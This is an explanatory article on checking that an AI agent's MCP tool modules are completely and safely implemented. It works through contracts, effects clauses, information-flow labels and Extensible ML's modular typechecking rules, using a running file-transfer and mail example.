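# Verifying that an AI agent's tools are completely and safely implemented across separately developed modules

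## Tools, modules and interfaces, and what complete and safe mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as moving a file, searching a mailbox or querying a database, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers call these actions tools. Different companies and volunteers write the tools, release them on their own schedules and often run them on their own machines, so whoever assembles an agent rarely has all the code in one place. That person still wants to know whether every action open to the agent has working code behind it, and whether any of that code does something it shouldn't. Programming language researchers worked on a closely related problem in the early 2000s, and much of their answer applies to agents.

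### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Agents usually connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. According to the release post for the July version of the standard, its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three pieces of software involved. The host is the application the user sees. It contains a client, which handles communication with one or more servers. Each server is an independent process that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or elsewhere on the internet.

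Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, uses a weather lookup as its example. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a definition of each tool: a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments and their types (here a single required string, the location). The client passes these definitions to the language model as text. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York". The client sends the name and argument in a `tools/call` request. The server runs whatever code it keeps under that name and returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions for the model to use.

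The model never sees the code during this exchange. It chooses a tool by its name, schema and description, and the protocol has no built-in way to confirm that the description is true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, describe another weather tool that also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service, none of which its description mentions. Their automated checker marked 9.93% of 19,200 description-code pairs from 2,214 servers as inconsistent. This figure is an estimate, because the checker relies on a language model's judgement, but it suggests that the problem extends well beyond a few careless developers.

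The formal part of the definitions is much better. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installable servers at random from the official public registry, got 195 to start, and found no fatal schema errors among their 2,766 tools. But a valid schema only specifies the form of a request. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, reached a similar conclusion after surveying 18 agent protocols, including MCP. They found that the protocols deliver and parse messages well but offer little for verifying that both sides interpret them the same way.

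A person could catch a bad call before it runs, and the specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call. But *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8% of the applications it covered execute tools at the model's request without asking for approval.

In MCP, a "tool" is a single named action, but people write, release and update servers, which usually offer several tools. (The median in Afsar's sample was 8 and the maximum 300.) It therefore helps to have separate terms for the action and the code that provides it. An *operation* is an action the agent can request by name. A *tool module* is a unit of code, developed and released separately, that implements operations; an MCP server is the usual case. A module's *interface* is everything it declares to others about its operations, as opposed to the code that carries them out. The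 *contract* is the part of the interface precise enough to check, such as what must hold before a call. An *effect* is anything a call does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or sending data over a network.

### Why the whole system is seldom open to inspection

A firm that writes and hosts every tool its agent uses can check those tools by collecting all the code and analysing it together, and it probably should. Most agents, though, use some tools that another party writes or hosts.

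Much of the code runs on someone else's computer. On 22 August 2026 Afsar counted 24,135 servers in the official registry, of which 49.7% were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% 39 days earlier. Users of such a service get an address to call and no package to install. Some of these services publish source code, but an outsider has no easy way to confirm that the remote machine runs it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used a separate snapshot of the registry from the same month, with 21,643 servers. He tried to fetch the source for the 79.4% whose entries pointed to a usable GitHub address, and obtained code for 66.3% of all the servers in the snapshot. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so those have to come from the servers or their source.

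A third count looks worse: *My Credentials, Please* (2026) started with 21,097 listings from nine registries, and only 34.2% reached the stage at which the study measured anything. But its filters removed forks and archived projects as well as remote services and listings with missing code, so some of the excluded listings could still be inspected.

The checker may learn little from a server's source code, because the server is often a thin layer over other software. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official servers. In 89% of them, an existing web service did all or part of the work, and 92% of the tools were bare wrappers that pass the request along. The source of such a tool shows which service it calls, but the behaviour that matters happens inside that service. Zhou and colleagues add that different organisations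 often build and run the client, the server and the login service, so there may be no single party who could give the checker access to everything.

The set of available servers also keeps changing. The registry grew by about 195 servers a day, net, between Afsar's two counts, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of the 464 internet-facing servers confirmed in one run were unreachable about three days later. A complete collection of the code would be out of date almost at once, and it couldn't include modules that haven't been written yet but that the agent may be calling next month.

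### Modular checking

The alternative is to check each module separately, using only its own code and the interfaces it depends on. Millstein, Bleckner and Chambers (2002) defined this idea precisely in *Modular Typechecking for Hierarchically Extensible Datatypes and Functions*, while designing EML, a programming language in which one module could add a new kind of data to an existing program and another could add a new function, without either author changing the original code. An earlier design with the same freedom had to put off some checks until link time, when all the modules are combined into one program. Millstein and colleagues list the problems this delay causes: errors surface late, separate teams can't each be sure of their own work, a library isn't guaranteed to behave correctly in every program that meets its requirements, and a small change can mean checking a lot of code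 again. The delay would be worse for agent tools, because their code may never all be combined in one place. The closest equivalent to link time is when the client connects to its servers, and it receives only interfaces from them.

Their definition has two conditions. First, a checker can examine each module *m* using other modules' interfaces but not their code. Second, it needs only the interfaces that *m* *statically depends upon*. Module *m* statically depends upon an interface *i* if *m* refers to a name that *i* defines, or if *m* statically depends upon another interface *i′* that refers to a name that *i* defines. In other words, *m* depends upon every interface that can be reached by following references, starting from the names in its own code.

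The second condition matters because it prevents an unrelated new server from changing earlier checks. Under the first condition alone, a checker could test each module against every interface in the registry, and each of those 195 new servers a day could then change the results for unrelated modules.

In one example from Millstein and colleagues, one module adds a union operation on sets and another adds a new kind of set built on hash tables. Neither module refers to the other, so neither module's check covers the union of two hash-table sets. Both modules can therefore pass their checks and still fail when combined, unless they also follow extra rules about which module must implement what.

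The definition is easier to apply to agent tools than the guarantee. EML was a single language whose type checker compared every module with its interface before anything ran. Tool modules are written in several languages, run as separate processes and may change from one day to the next. MCP does not ensure that the running code matches what the server declared, so someone has to verify the match for each module or enforce it on every call.

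### A running example

Four small modules, each written by a different team, are enough to show most of the difficulties. The core module declares a type called *storage item*, meaning anything that can hold content, and one operation, `transfer(source, destination)`, whose arguments are both storage items. LocalFiles adds files and folders on the user's machine as one kind of storage item, and CloudDrive adds documents and folders in an online drive as another. Mail adds its own operation, `send(message, recipient)`. LocalFiles and CloudDrive both refer to names in the core module but not to each other.

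The organisation that runs the agent has one policy: private content never reaches anyone outside the organisation.

Two kinds of item are enough to leave a gap, because `transfer` then has four pairings of source and destination. The LocalFiles team will naturally write the local-to-local transfer, and the CloudDrive team the drive-to-drive one. But each team may assume that copying a local file to the drive is the other's job, or both may write it, and neither team can tell which has happened from the interfaces its check may use.

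The policy also spans the modules. `send` is the obvious risk, but `transfer` can also break the policy if the destination is a drive folder shared with an outside supplier. The agent can also read a private file with one module and paste a paragraph of it into a message for Mail, which receives plain text with no sign of where it came from.

### Complete and safe

Millstein and colleagues wanted every function to be "completely and unambiguously implemented", and the word *complete* here covers both halves of that phrase. An implementation is complete if, for every admissible argument of every operation, exactly one implementation applies. It can fail in two ways. For some argument there may be no implementation, as when nobody wrote the copy from local file to drive. Or there may be two with no rule for choosing between them, as when both teams did. A *default case*, an implementation that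 applies when no more specific one does, counts only where it is needed, so a default together with a special case still makes one implementation per argument. (Logicians use "complete" for something else, a system in which every truth of a certain kind has a proof. That sense plays no part here.)

An implementation is *safe* if every call the contract allows complies with the stated policy and has no effects beyond those declared. Shi and colleagues write the second requirement as Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ_claim, meaning that the code's actual effects must be a subset of those its description claims. An implementation can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A file search that indexes the entire disk without declaring it leaks nothing to outsiders but is still unsafe in this sense. A drive module that declares "creates a public link to each copied file" satisfies the subset relation but breaks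 the policy when someone copies a private file.

Neither property implies the other, as two file-search tools that Shi and colleagues use as illustrations show. One returns the right local matches but also uploads the user's query to a remote server, so it is complete but not safe. Another is described as searching both local and cloud files, but its code searches only the local ones. That tool may well be safe, since it does nothing undeclared, but it is incomplete because the cloud search is missing. The same can happen with CloudDrive. If its team never implements copying from the drive to a local folder, private content can't leak by that route, but a user who asks for such a copy gets an error.

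A module can also be both complete and safe but still useless. Suppose the only implementation of `transfer` is a default case that refuses every request. The module is complete because exactly one implementation applies to every pair of arguments, and it is safe because no call has any effect.

The contract leaves room for a quieter version of the same trick. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) models an agent's tool as a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds when a call with input i can take the system from state s to state s′. Its examples include a `send` tool much like Mail's, which takes a document and a recipient. Adding a precondition Pre, a condition that must hold before the call, gives a narrower relation:

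D′(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

For Mail, a sensible Pre would be that either the message contains nothing private or the recipient belongs to the organisation. But if Pre is false for every input, D′ is empty, and the module is trivially complete and safe because there are no admissible calls for either definition to apply to. So how much "complete" and "safe" tell us about a module depends on its contract. A useful contract also has to state what a successful call achieves, such as that the source's content is now at the destination, and when the caller is entitled to that result. An implementation that always refuses would fail such a contract.

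### The order of the work

A team that wants to show that its agent's tools are completely and safely implemented starts by writing the interfaces, because checks may not rely on anything else about other people's modules. It then confirms that every operation has exactly one implementation for each admissible argument. Next, each module's owner checks its code against its own interface, and someone combines the results into a claim about the whole agent. This combination step is the main test of the policy on private content. All of these steps assume ordinary written code. A language model that makes the calls breaks some of the assumptions, as does a trained classifier inside a tool, so the team has to work out which guarantees still hold. Whenever a module changes, the team also has to determine which results remain valid and which checks must be run again.

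## Writing an interface that can be checked

An interface can consist of a name, a list of arguments and a sentence of English. A checker can compare calls with the name and arguments, but it can't do much with the sentence. Each clause added in a precise form lets the checker catch another kind of fault. The contract for `transfer` and `send` can grow one level at a time.

### The contract of `transfer` and `send`

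The lowest level is the name and the schema:

```
transfer(source: StorageItem, destination: StorageItem)
send(message: Text, recipient: EmailAddress)
```

These two lines are enough to catch a call to an operation that doesn't exist, a missing recipient, or a number in place of an address. A schema can also rule out some combinations of arguments. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built two versions of a mock banking tool that require a compliance code for payments above $10,000. One states this rule only in the English description of an argument, and the other states it in the schema, as an `if`/`then` condition. Caldeira had an agent request a $12,500 payment from each version without the code. The version with the English rule returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent didn't try again. The version with the schema rule named the missing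 field, so the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, tried again and succeeded. This was a staged demonstration, since Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call. The schema could also only compare the code with a fixed value, so it couldn't check whether anyone had approved the payment.

A schema covers the arguments and nothing else. Whether the source exists, or whether the user may write to the folder, depends on the state of the system when the call arrives. Preconditions can refer to that state, and so can postconditions, which the implementation promises to meet afterwards:

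```
transfer
  requires  source exists and the user may read it
            destination is a folder the user may write to
            destination is neither source nor inside it
  ensures   destination holds a new item with source's name and content
            source is unchanged
send
  requires  message is not empty
  ensures   the mail server has accepted message, unaltered, for recipient
```

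Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language in the 1980s, called this way of working *design by contract*. The caller must ensure that the precondition is true, and the implementation must then make the postcondition true. If the precondition is false, the contract places no requirements on the implementation.

Postconditions expose wrong results. The line "source is unchanged" specifies that "transfer" means copying rather than moving. Without it, LocalFiles might delete the original while CloudDrive kept it, and both would pass their checks. The promise for `send` is deliberately limited because no code at the sender's end can guarantee that a message arrives.

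Code can keep every promise so far and still do something else on the side, such as creating a public link to the new copy. A list of permitted effects rules this out, provided that everyone reads it as a closed list:

```
transfer
  effects   reads source; creates one item in destination
            contacts only the services that store source and destination
            changes nobody's access to anything
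send
  effects   sends one message to recipient
            saves one copy in the user's sent folder
```

Other faults appear only in a sequence of calls. Suppose the connection breaks after Mail has sent a message but before its reply reaches the client. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client can no longer pick up the lost reply and must issue the call again as a new request. For a weather lookup that is harmless, but here the recipient may get the same message twice. A rule of order prevents it:

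```
send
  order     after a broken connection, no repeat of the same call until the
            sent folder shows that the message did not go
transfer
  order     no rule; the same call may be repeated
```

`transfer` needs no such rule as long as a second attempt finds the name already taken and stops.

None of these clauses mentions the organisation's policy on private content yet. It comes in with information-flow labels, which are marks on data saying who may receive it, carried along as programs use the data:

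```
transfer
  labels    the new item has the same label as source
            if source is private, everyone who can open destination
            belongs to the organisation
send
  labels    if message is private, recipient belongs to the organisation
```

These lines reveal when an accurate copy reaches the wrong people. They also assume that a message has a label, but Mail receives plain text, so the step that combines the modules has to supply the label.

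The last level lists the ways in which a call may fail:

```
transfer
  fails     NameTaken       only if destination has an item of that name
            NoSpace         only if source is larger than the space left
            Unavailable     only if a storage service did not answer
            in each case, nothing has changed
send
  fails     Rejected        only if the mail server refused; nothing was sent
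            OutcomeUnknown  only if the connection to the mail server broke;
                            the message may have gone
```

Each failure has a condition attached, and the conditions are what keep out an implementation that refuses every request. Let *i* be the input, *s* and *s′* the states before and after the call, and *r* the result. The contract then requires, for every call:

Pre(i, s) ⇒ [r = ok ∧ Post(i, s, s′)] ∨ [r = f ∧ When_f(i, s) ∧ After_f(i, s, s′), for some declared failure f]

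In words, if the precondition held, the call either succeeded and met its postcondition, or failed for a declared reason that really applied and left the state as declared for that failure. If CloudDrive can't copy documents to the local disk, its team has to declare an additional failure for that pairing, so anyone who assembles an agent can see the gap in advance. `Unavailable` is the weak point in the list of failures because an implementation could report it every time without trying to reach the drive, and only its code or network traffic would reveal this.

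### What an MCP server can declare

MCP's fields can hold little of this contract. The newest version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. Besides its name, description and input schema, a tool definition in the July version can have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations.

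| Part of the contract | Where a server can declare it |
|---|---|
| Name and argument types | `name`, `inputSchema` |
| Preconditions | `inputSchema` if they concern the arguments alone, otherwise only the description |
| Postconditions | `outputSchema` for the form of the returned value, otherwise only the description |
| Effects | four yes-or-no hints in `annotations` |
| Rules of order | only the description |
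| Information-flow labels | no field |
| Possible failures | no field; a failed call returns an error when it happens |

The schemas are the strongest part, and the July version improved them. Earlier versions offered only basic keywords for inputs, but servers may now use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, the current edition of a widely used schema language, including conditions like Caldeira's. A server that declares an output schema must return results that conform to it, and clients should check that they do. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also forbids clients from automatically fetching definitions that a schema refers to elsewhere on the web. If a definition is missing for that reason, the client should reject the schema, because a rule that failed to load would otherwise let every call through.

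Rules about the order of calls are harder to check. The Model Context Protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that needs to connect them returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and expects it back as an argument in later calls. The protocol treats this handle as an ordinary string. It recommends that the tool's description state how long a basket lasts, but a checker can't test that description, although the model can read it.

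A client that looked up contracts by tool and server names alone could apply a contract to the wrong code. A tool's name should be unique within one server, but two servers may both offer `search`, and the protocol does not verify the name a server reports for itself.

The four hints are the nearest thing MCP has to an effects clause. Model Context Protocol's software kit for Python defines them as follows:

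| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if absent | `transfer` | `send` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | it may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | false | false |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | true | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it may interact with an open range of outside entities | true | true | true |

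The defaults for missing hints are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unmarked tool as potentially destructive. But the protocol checks neither hints nor descriptions. A server can declare itself read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes in a blog post on the annotations that if a proposed annotation is only useful when it is true, it is really a contract and belongs in the part of the system that authorises or runs the calls.

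Accurate hints wouldn't be enough either, because they are too coarse. A `transfer` that publishes a link to each copy could correctly have the same four values as one that doesn't. Several proposals would add finer annotations. The closest to information-flow labels is a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations, which was still a draft in March 2026. The Model Context Protocol interest group formed to compare such ideas counts six competing proposals.

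### Who writes the contract, and how strict to make it

The publisher of a module knows what its code does and can write the postconditions and effects with some confidence, but doesn't know who belongs to the organisation that will run the agent or what that organisation's policy is. A careless or dishonest publisher may also declare too little. The deploying organisation knows its policy well but knows very little about the code.

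A sensible split between the publisher and the organisation follows from an old rule of program logic. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. If {P} C {Q} is true, P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′, then {P′} C {Q′} is also true. So without anyone checking the code again, the organisation may forbid calls that the publisher allows and rely on less than the publisher promises, but it may not allow more calls or rely on more.

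The two label lines of `transfer` differ under this rule. The line about who can open the destination only forbids some calls, so the organisation can add it alone. The line about the new item's label adds a guarantee, so the LocalFiles and CloudDrive teams have to accept it and show that their code satisfies it. Both teams already depend on the core module, so anything they share belongs there. An organisation that runs both the client and the servers can also include its clauses in `_meta`, a field for custom data in each tool definition, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore them.

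The strictness of preconditions and postconditions determines how work is divided between the caller and the implementation. A strong precondition gives the caller more to do. If `transfer` required that the destination have no item of the same name, the agent would need to check before every copy, and another program could still create such an item between the check and the copy. Treating the name clash as a declared failure avoids both problems. An overly strong precondition also lets the implementation omit cases that users care about. A weak postcondition gives the caller little information. For example, "destination has changed" would be true after a successful copy, a half-finished one or an accidental deletion. A postcondition can also be too strong, such as a promise that every message arrives within a minute.

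Meyer's division of labour lets an implementation assume that the caller has met the precondition, but MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The contract for an agent's tool should therefore also require that a call that breaks a precondition end in an error and change nothing.

### Contracts drafted by language models

Having a language model draft all this can save the time of writing it by hand for every operation, but the evidence so far suggests that such drafts are often wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in verifying agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This result is a reason for caution with tool contracts more than an estimate of how often drafts of them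 would be wrong. The review goes back to 2022, so older models may account for part of the result, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* reports a more recent test, closer to the situation of a tool module, in which models received a plain-language requirement and code that did not meet it.

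*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether models shown faulty programs would write specifications that follow the requirement, so that a verifier rejects the code. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was both well-formed and consistent with the requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the verifier accepted the faulty program, which the paper attributes more often to models following the code's mistake than to clauses that were too weak. The true success rate could be higher, because 41.68% of the well-formed specifications from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, could not be clearly judged. Still, the result is a good reason not to show a module's code to the model that drafts its contract.

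A contract drafted for correct code can also be wrong. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a contract for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The verifier accepted the contract, but its precondition excluded characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles properly. Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so code that turned every "b" into "Q" would have passed.

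*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports no overly weak specifications among the 108 problems its system solved. The system used test cases to judge the drafts, which suggests that a model can draft useful specifications when something other than the model or the verifier judges them.

### Finding the errors in a contract

Here is a contract for `transfer` that any code satisfies, provided it returns at all:

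```
transfer
  requires  source and destination are storage items
  ensures   the call returns ok or reports an error
  effects   may read and write storage and use the network
```

A contract can be so weak that a verifier would approve a module that deletes the source, uploads it to a stranger and returns "ok". *Containment Verification* (2026) calls such a specification vacuous. It calls a specification non-discriminating if a deliberately unsafe variant also satisfies it. The paper tests its own machine-written proofs for both defects by stripping a proof of its substance and by planting a plausible mistake in one, and it requires the verifier to reject the result each time.

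The same idea works for tool contracts if the checker alters the code. The checker takes an implementation of `transfer` that passes its check, introduces a fault and runs the check again. If the check still passes, the contract has a gap. The vacuous contract accepts three faulty versions that the full contract rejects: one that deletes the source, which breaks a postcondition; one that publishes a link, which breaks the effects clause; and one that always returns `NoSpace`, which breaks the condition on that failure.

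Software can produce many of these faults automatically. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) swaps operators, such as plus for minus or "and" for "or", to make up to five faulty versions of each program, and uses a language model to write subtler bugs where swaps aren't enough. Swapping operators will rarely make a program create a public link, though, so someone checking tools should write the faults that involve effects and labels by hand.

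A checker who can't alter a remote service's code can alter its results instead. *SpecRL* (2026) starts from correct pairs of input and output, has a model propose plausible wrong outputs, and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects. With precondition P and postcondition Q, the formula P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) should be true for every correct output y and false for every wrong one. This also exposes a precondition that is too strong, because where P(x) is false, the formula is true for any output and the specification fails to reject the wrong ones. The method can raise false alarms when an operation has several right answers. For example, if a tool may list files in any order, the model might propose a reversed list as a wrong output, and the specification would lose points for correctly accepting it.

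When a language model repairs a contract after a failed check, the repair also needs review because the easiest fix is to weaken the contract's guarantees. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) therefore compares the conditions a model returns with those it received and classifies them as equivalent, stronger, weaker or otherwise changed.

All of these tests depend on someone having thought of the fault, so they will miss a policy requirement that nobody turned into a clause or a fault. To find such gaps, it helps to go through the policy phrase by phrase and identify the clause that enforces each one. For "private content never reaches anyone outside the organisation", the labels cover "private content", including copies, and the membership conditions on `transfer` and `send` cover "reaches anyone outside". No clause enforces "never", because `transfer`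 checks who can open the destination only at the moment of the call, and a colleague may share that folder with a supplier a week later. The organisation can either write a contract for changes of access, which would forbid sharing a folder that holds private items, or accept a policy that covers only the agent's own calls.

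## Checking that every operation has exactly one implementation

The contract for `transfer` covers every copy between storage items but doesn't specify which module's code will do the copying. A call can meet every precondition and still have no implementation, or have two that apply equally well.

Programming language researchers divide typechecking into two parts. *Client-side typechecking* confirms that each call is well formed, with arguments of the declared types. *Implementation-side typechecking* confirms that every operation has exactly one implementation for each well-formed call. Suppose a user asks the agent to copy a drive document to a folder on a laptop. The document and the folder are both storage items, so the call passes the client-side check. If nobody implemented copying from the drive to a laptop, only an implementation-side check will find the gap before the user does.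 In MCP, comparing arguments with the input schema is a client-side check, and the protocol has no implementation-side check.

### How a call finds its code

In EML (short for Extensible ML), the language that Millstein and colleagues designed, the code for an operation comes in separate pieces called *cases*, and each case has a pattern that specifies the arguments it accepts. Let P_c be the set of arguments that case *c* accepts. For a call with argument *v*, the applicable cases are those with v ∈ P_c. One case is more specific than another if it accepts a strict subset of the other's arguments. EML runs the applicable case that is more specific than all the other applicable ones, whatever order the authors wrote them in. An operation is therefore complete if

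for every admissible v, there is exactly one c with v ∈ P_c such that P_c ⊂ P_d for every other d with v ∈ P_d.

The condition fails if no case applies, or if several apply and none is more specific than all the rest.

Older languages made it easy to check that every operation has exactly one implementation, because they restricted what other people could add. In a traditional functional language, the author of an operation writes all its cases together, and nobody can add a new kind of data later. In a traditional object-oriented language, anyone can add a new kind of data, but only its author can give it new operations. In both, one module contains all the code needed for the check. EML's rules are worth borrowing for agent tools because neither EML nor agent tools have these restrictions.

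### Two modules that pass alone and fail together

The obvious modular check looks for gaps and ties among the kinds and cases that one module can see. Millstein and colleagues show that this is unsound, meaning that it accepts programs that fail when they run. Their example has a module that declares shapes and an operation `intersect`, a module that handles a circle with any shape, and a module that handles any shape with a rectangle. The same thing can happen with storage:

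```
core        abstract kind StorageItem
            transfer(source: StorageItem, destination: StorageItem)
LocalFiles  kind Local    case transfer(Local, any)
CloudDrive  kind Cloud    case transfer(any, Cloud)
```

Both teams have made a reasonable choice. The LocalFiles team knows how to read from the disk, so it handles every copy that starts there, while the CloudDrive team knows how to upload, so it handles every copy that ends in the cloud drive.

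All three modules pass. StorageItem is *abstract*, which means that every actual item belongs to some more particular kind, and core knows of no such kinds, so it has nothing to check. The only pair of actual kinds that LocalFiles can see is (Local, Local), which its case covers. CloudDrive sees only (Cloud, Cloud), which its own case covers. The trouble appears when an agent uses both:

| Source | Destination | Cases that apply | Result |
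|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | LocalFiles | one implementation |
| Local | Cloud | LocalFiles and CloudDrive | two, neither more specific |
| Cloud | Local | none | no implementation |
| Cloud | Cloud | CloudDrive | one implementation |

For a copy from the disk to the drive, the LocalFiles case is more specific about the source and the CloudDrive case is more specific about the destination, so neither takes precedence. Neither team could have prevented this by being more careful, because the other module may not have existed when the check ran.

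### The three rules of Extensible ML

EML prevents both failures by settling in advance who has to write which cases. The declaration of each operation marks one argument as the *owner position*, written with a `#`. The mark has no effect when the program runs. An operation is *internal* if the module that declares it also declares the type in its owner position, and *external* if another module declares that type. Three rules then apply:

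- The global default rule: a module that declares an external operation must include a case that accepts every admissible argument.
- The local default rule: a module that adds a concrete (that is, not abstract) kind must have a case for each internal operation on that kind. The case accepts the new kind in the owner position and anything in the other positions. The module may write this case or inherit it from a broader kind.
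- The placement rule: a case must be in the module that declares the operation or in the module that declares the kind in the case's owner position.

Suppose core marks the source, so the declaration becomes `transfer(#source, destination)`. LocalFiles passes as it is. CloudDrive now fails the local default rule, because it has no case with a drive document as the source. It also fails the placement rule, because its case has a general storage item in the owner position, and core declares both that type and `transfer`. The CloudDrive team has to replace its case with `transfer(Cloud, any)`, and the four pairs become:

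| Source | Destination | Case that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | `transfer(Local, any)` in LocalFiles |
| Local | Cloud | `transfer(Local, any)` in LocalFiles |
| Cloud | Local | `transfer(Cloud, any)` in CloudDrive |
| Cloud | Cloud | `transfer(Cloud, any)` in CloudDrive |

The CloudDrive team may also add a `transfer(Cloud, Cloud)` case that copies within the drive without downloading anything. Two cases then apply to the pair `(Cloud, Cloud)`, but the new one is more specific, so there is still exactly one to run.

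The rules now require LocalFiles to copy files into a drive that its developers didn't know about. A set example from Millstein and colleagues shows how to do this. Their general case for the union of two sets lists the elements of one and adds them to the other. It works even for kinds of set that didn't exist when they wrote it, because every kind has to implement listing and adding. Core could likewise declare one operation that reads an item, with the item in the owner position, and another that creates an item in a folder, with the folder in the owner position. LocalFiles would then read the file and call the create operation on the destination, and CloudDrive's own code would do the upload. Without such operations, LocalFiles could only refuse unfamiliar destinations, which would still be complete but much less useful.

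Core could equally have marked the destination as the owner. CloudDrive's original case would then have passed, and the LocalFiles team would have had to change its code. One argument for this choice is that the policy on private content depends on who can open the destination, which the destination's own module is best placed to determine. If the source is the owner, core needs another operation to report who can open an item.

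Three rules about individual modules are enough to protect every combination of modules. Take any call to `transfer`, and let K be the kind of its source. The module that declares K has a case for K with any destination, so at least one case applies. Suppose that two cases apply. The placement rule puts each of them either in core or in the module that declares the kind in its owner position. In EML a kind has only one parent, so all the kinds that K belongs to form a single line from K up to StorageItem. A module that declares a lower kind on that line depends on the modules that declare the higher ones, and every module with a case for `transfer` depends on core. One of the two modules therefore has access to both cases, and its check will report a tie.

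Millstein and colleagues proved that, in a small formal version of EML, every well-typed call has a most specific applicable case. The theorem guarantees that there is code to run, but not that the code is correct. They had built only a prototype interpreter and left case studies for later, so the paper has no evidence on how often the rules hinder programmers.

The restriction to one parent matters for storage too. The sync team might want to declare a kind of folder that is both Local and Cloud, because it exists both on the disk and in the drive. If that folder were the source, the LocalFiles and CloudDrive cases would both apply, and neither module refers to the other. Languages that let a kind inherit code from several parents need an extra rule to resolve this. The simplest solution is for the sync team to pick one parent.

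### An operation added later

Some months later a new team writes a module called Sharing, with an operation that takes away a person's access to an item:

```
revoke_access(#item: StorageItem, person: EmailAddress)
  ensures   person can no longer open item
  fails     NotSupported  only if no other case covers this kind of item;
                          nothing has changed
  case (any, any)         return NotSupported
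```

Core declares StorageItem and Sharing declares `revoke_access`, so the operation is external. The LocalFiles and CloudDrive teams may never have heard of it, so their modules shouldn't fail a check because of it. The global default rule instead requires Sharing to provide a default case. That case covers local files, drive documents and any kind added later, so the operation is complete from the first day.

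The condition on `NotSupported` refers to every other module, so it would normally be hard to check. But if only the default case returns this error, the condition is always true, because the default runs only when no more specific case applies.

A default that refuses still doesn't revoke anything, so someone has to write a case for drive documents. The placement rule allows the case in Sharing, which declares the operation, or in CloudDrive, which declares the kind. If both teams write one, each module refers to the other, and both checks find the duplicate.

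If the Sharing team made the default return "ok" instead, the operation would still be complete, but it could break its postcondition. Returning "ok" could be correct for local files, since a file on one person's laptop has no sharing to revoke, but the default also covers kinds of file that don't exist yet. If one of those allows sharing, the agent would tell the user that a supplier had lost access when nothing had changed.

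### What the rules forbid

A company that specialises in moving data might write a very fast copy from local disks to the drive. The company can't add this to `transfer`, because it declares neither the operation nor local files. Millstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the union of two hash-table sets as an example. A programmer who uses both the union module and the hash-table module can't add a special case for the combination, and has to accept the general implementation or change the hash-table module.

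The data company has two ways around the rule. It can persuade the LocalFiles team to add a `transfer(Local, Cloud)` case, which is allowed if LocalFiles refers to CloudDrive's interface. It can also declare its own operation, `bulk_upload`, with a default case that rejects everything except local files going to the drive. With the second option, the agent has to choose between two operations that can do the same job.

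The rules also sometimes require code that will never run. If LocalFiles and CloudDrive were the only storage modules that would ever exist, a default for other kinds would be useless, but a modular check can't establish that there will be no others.

Hiding an operation can break the guarantee as well. Suppose core leaves its `preview` operation out of its published interface, but its public `describe` operation calls `preview`. The check on CloudDrive doesn't cover `preview`, so CloudDrive passes without implementing it, and `describe` fails when called on a drive document. EML allows a module to hide declarations only if they could have formed a separate module and passed the check there. Core must therefore include a default `preview` for all storage items.

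### Other ways to close the gap

The simplest alternative is a closed set of kinds. EML lets a module *seal* a type so that no other module can add kinds of it directly. If core declared Local and Cloud itself and sealed all three types, the author of a new operation could cover each kind without a default. This suits an organisation that controls all its storage modules. But adding a third kind of storage would mean changing core, and existing operations might need new cases for it.

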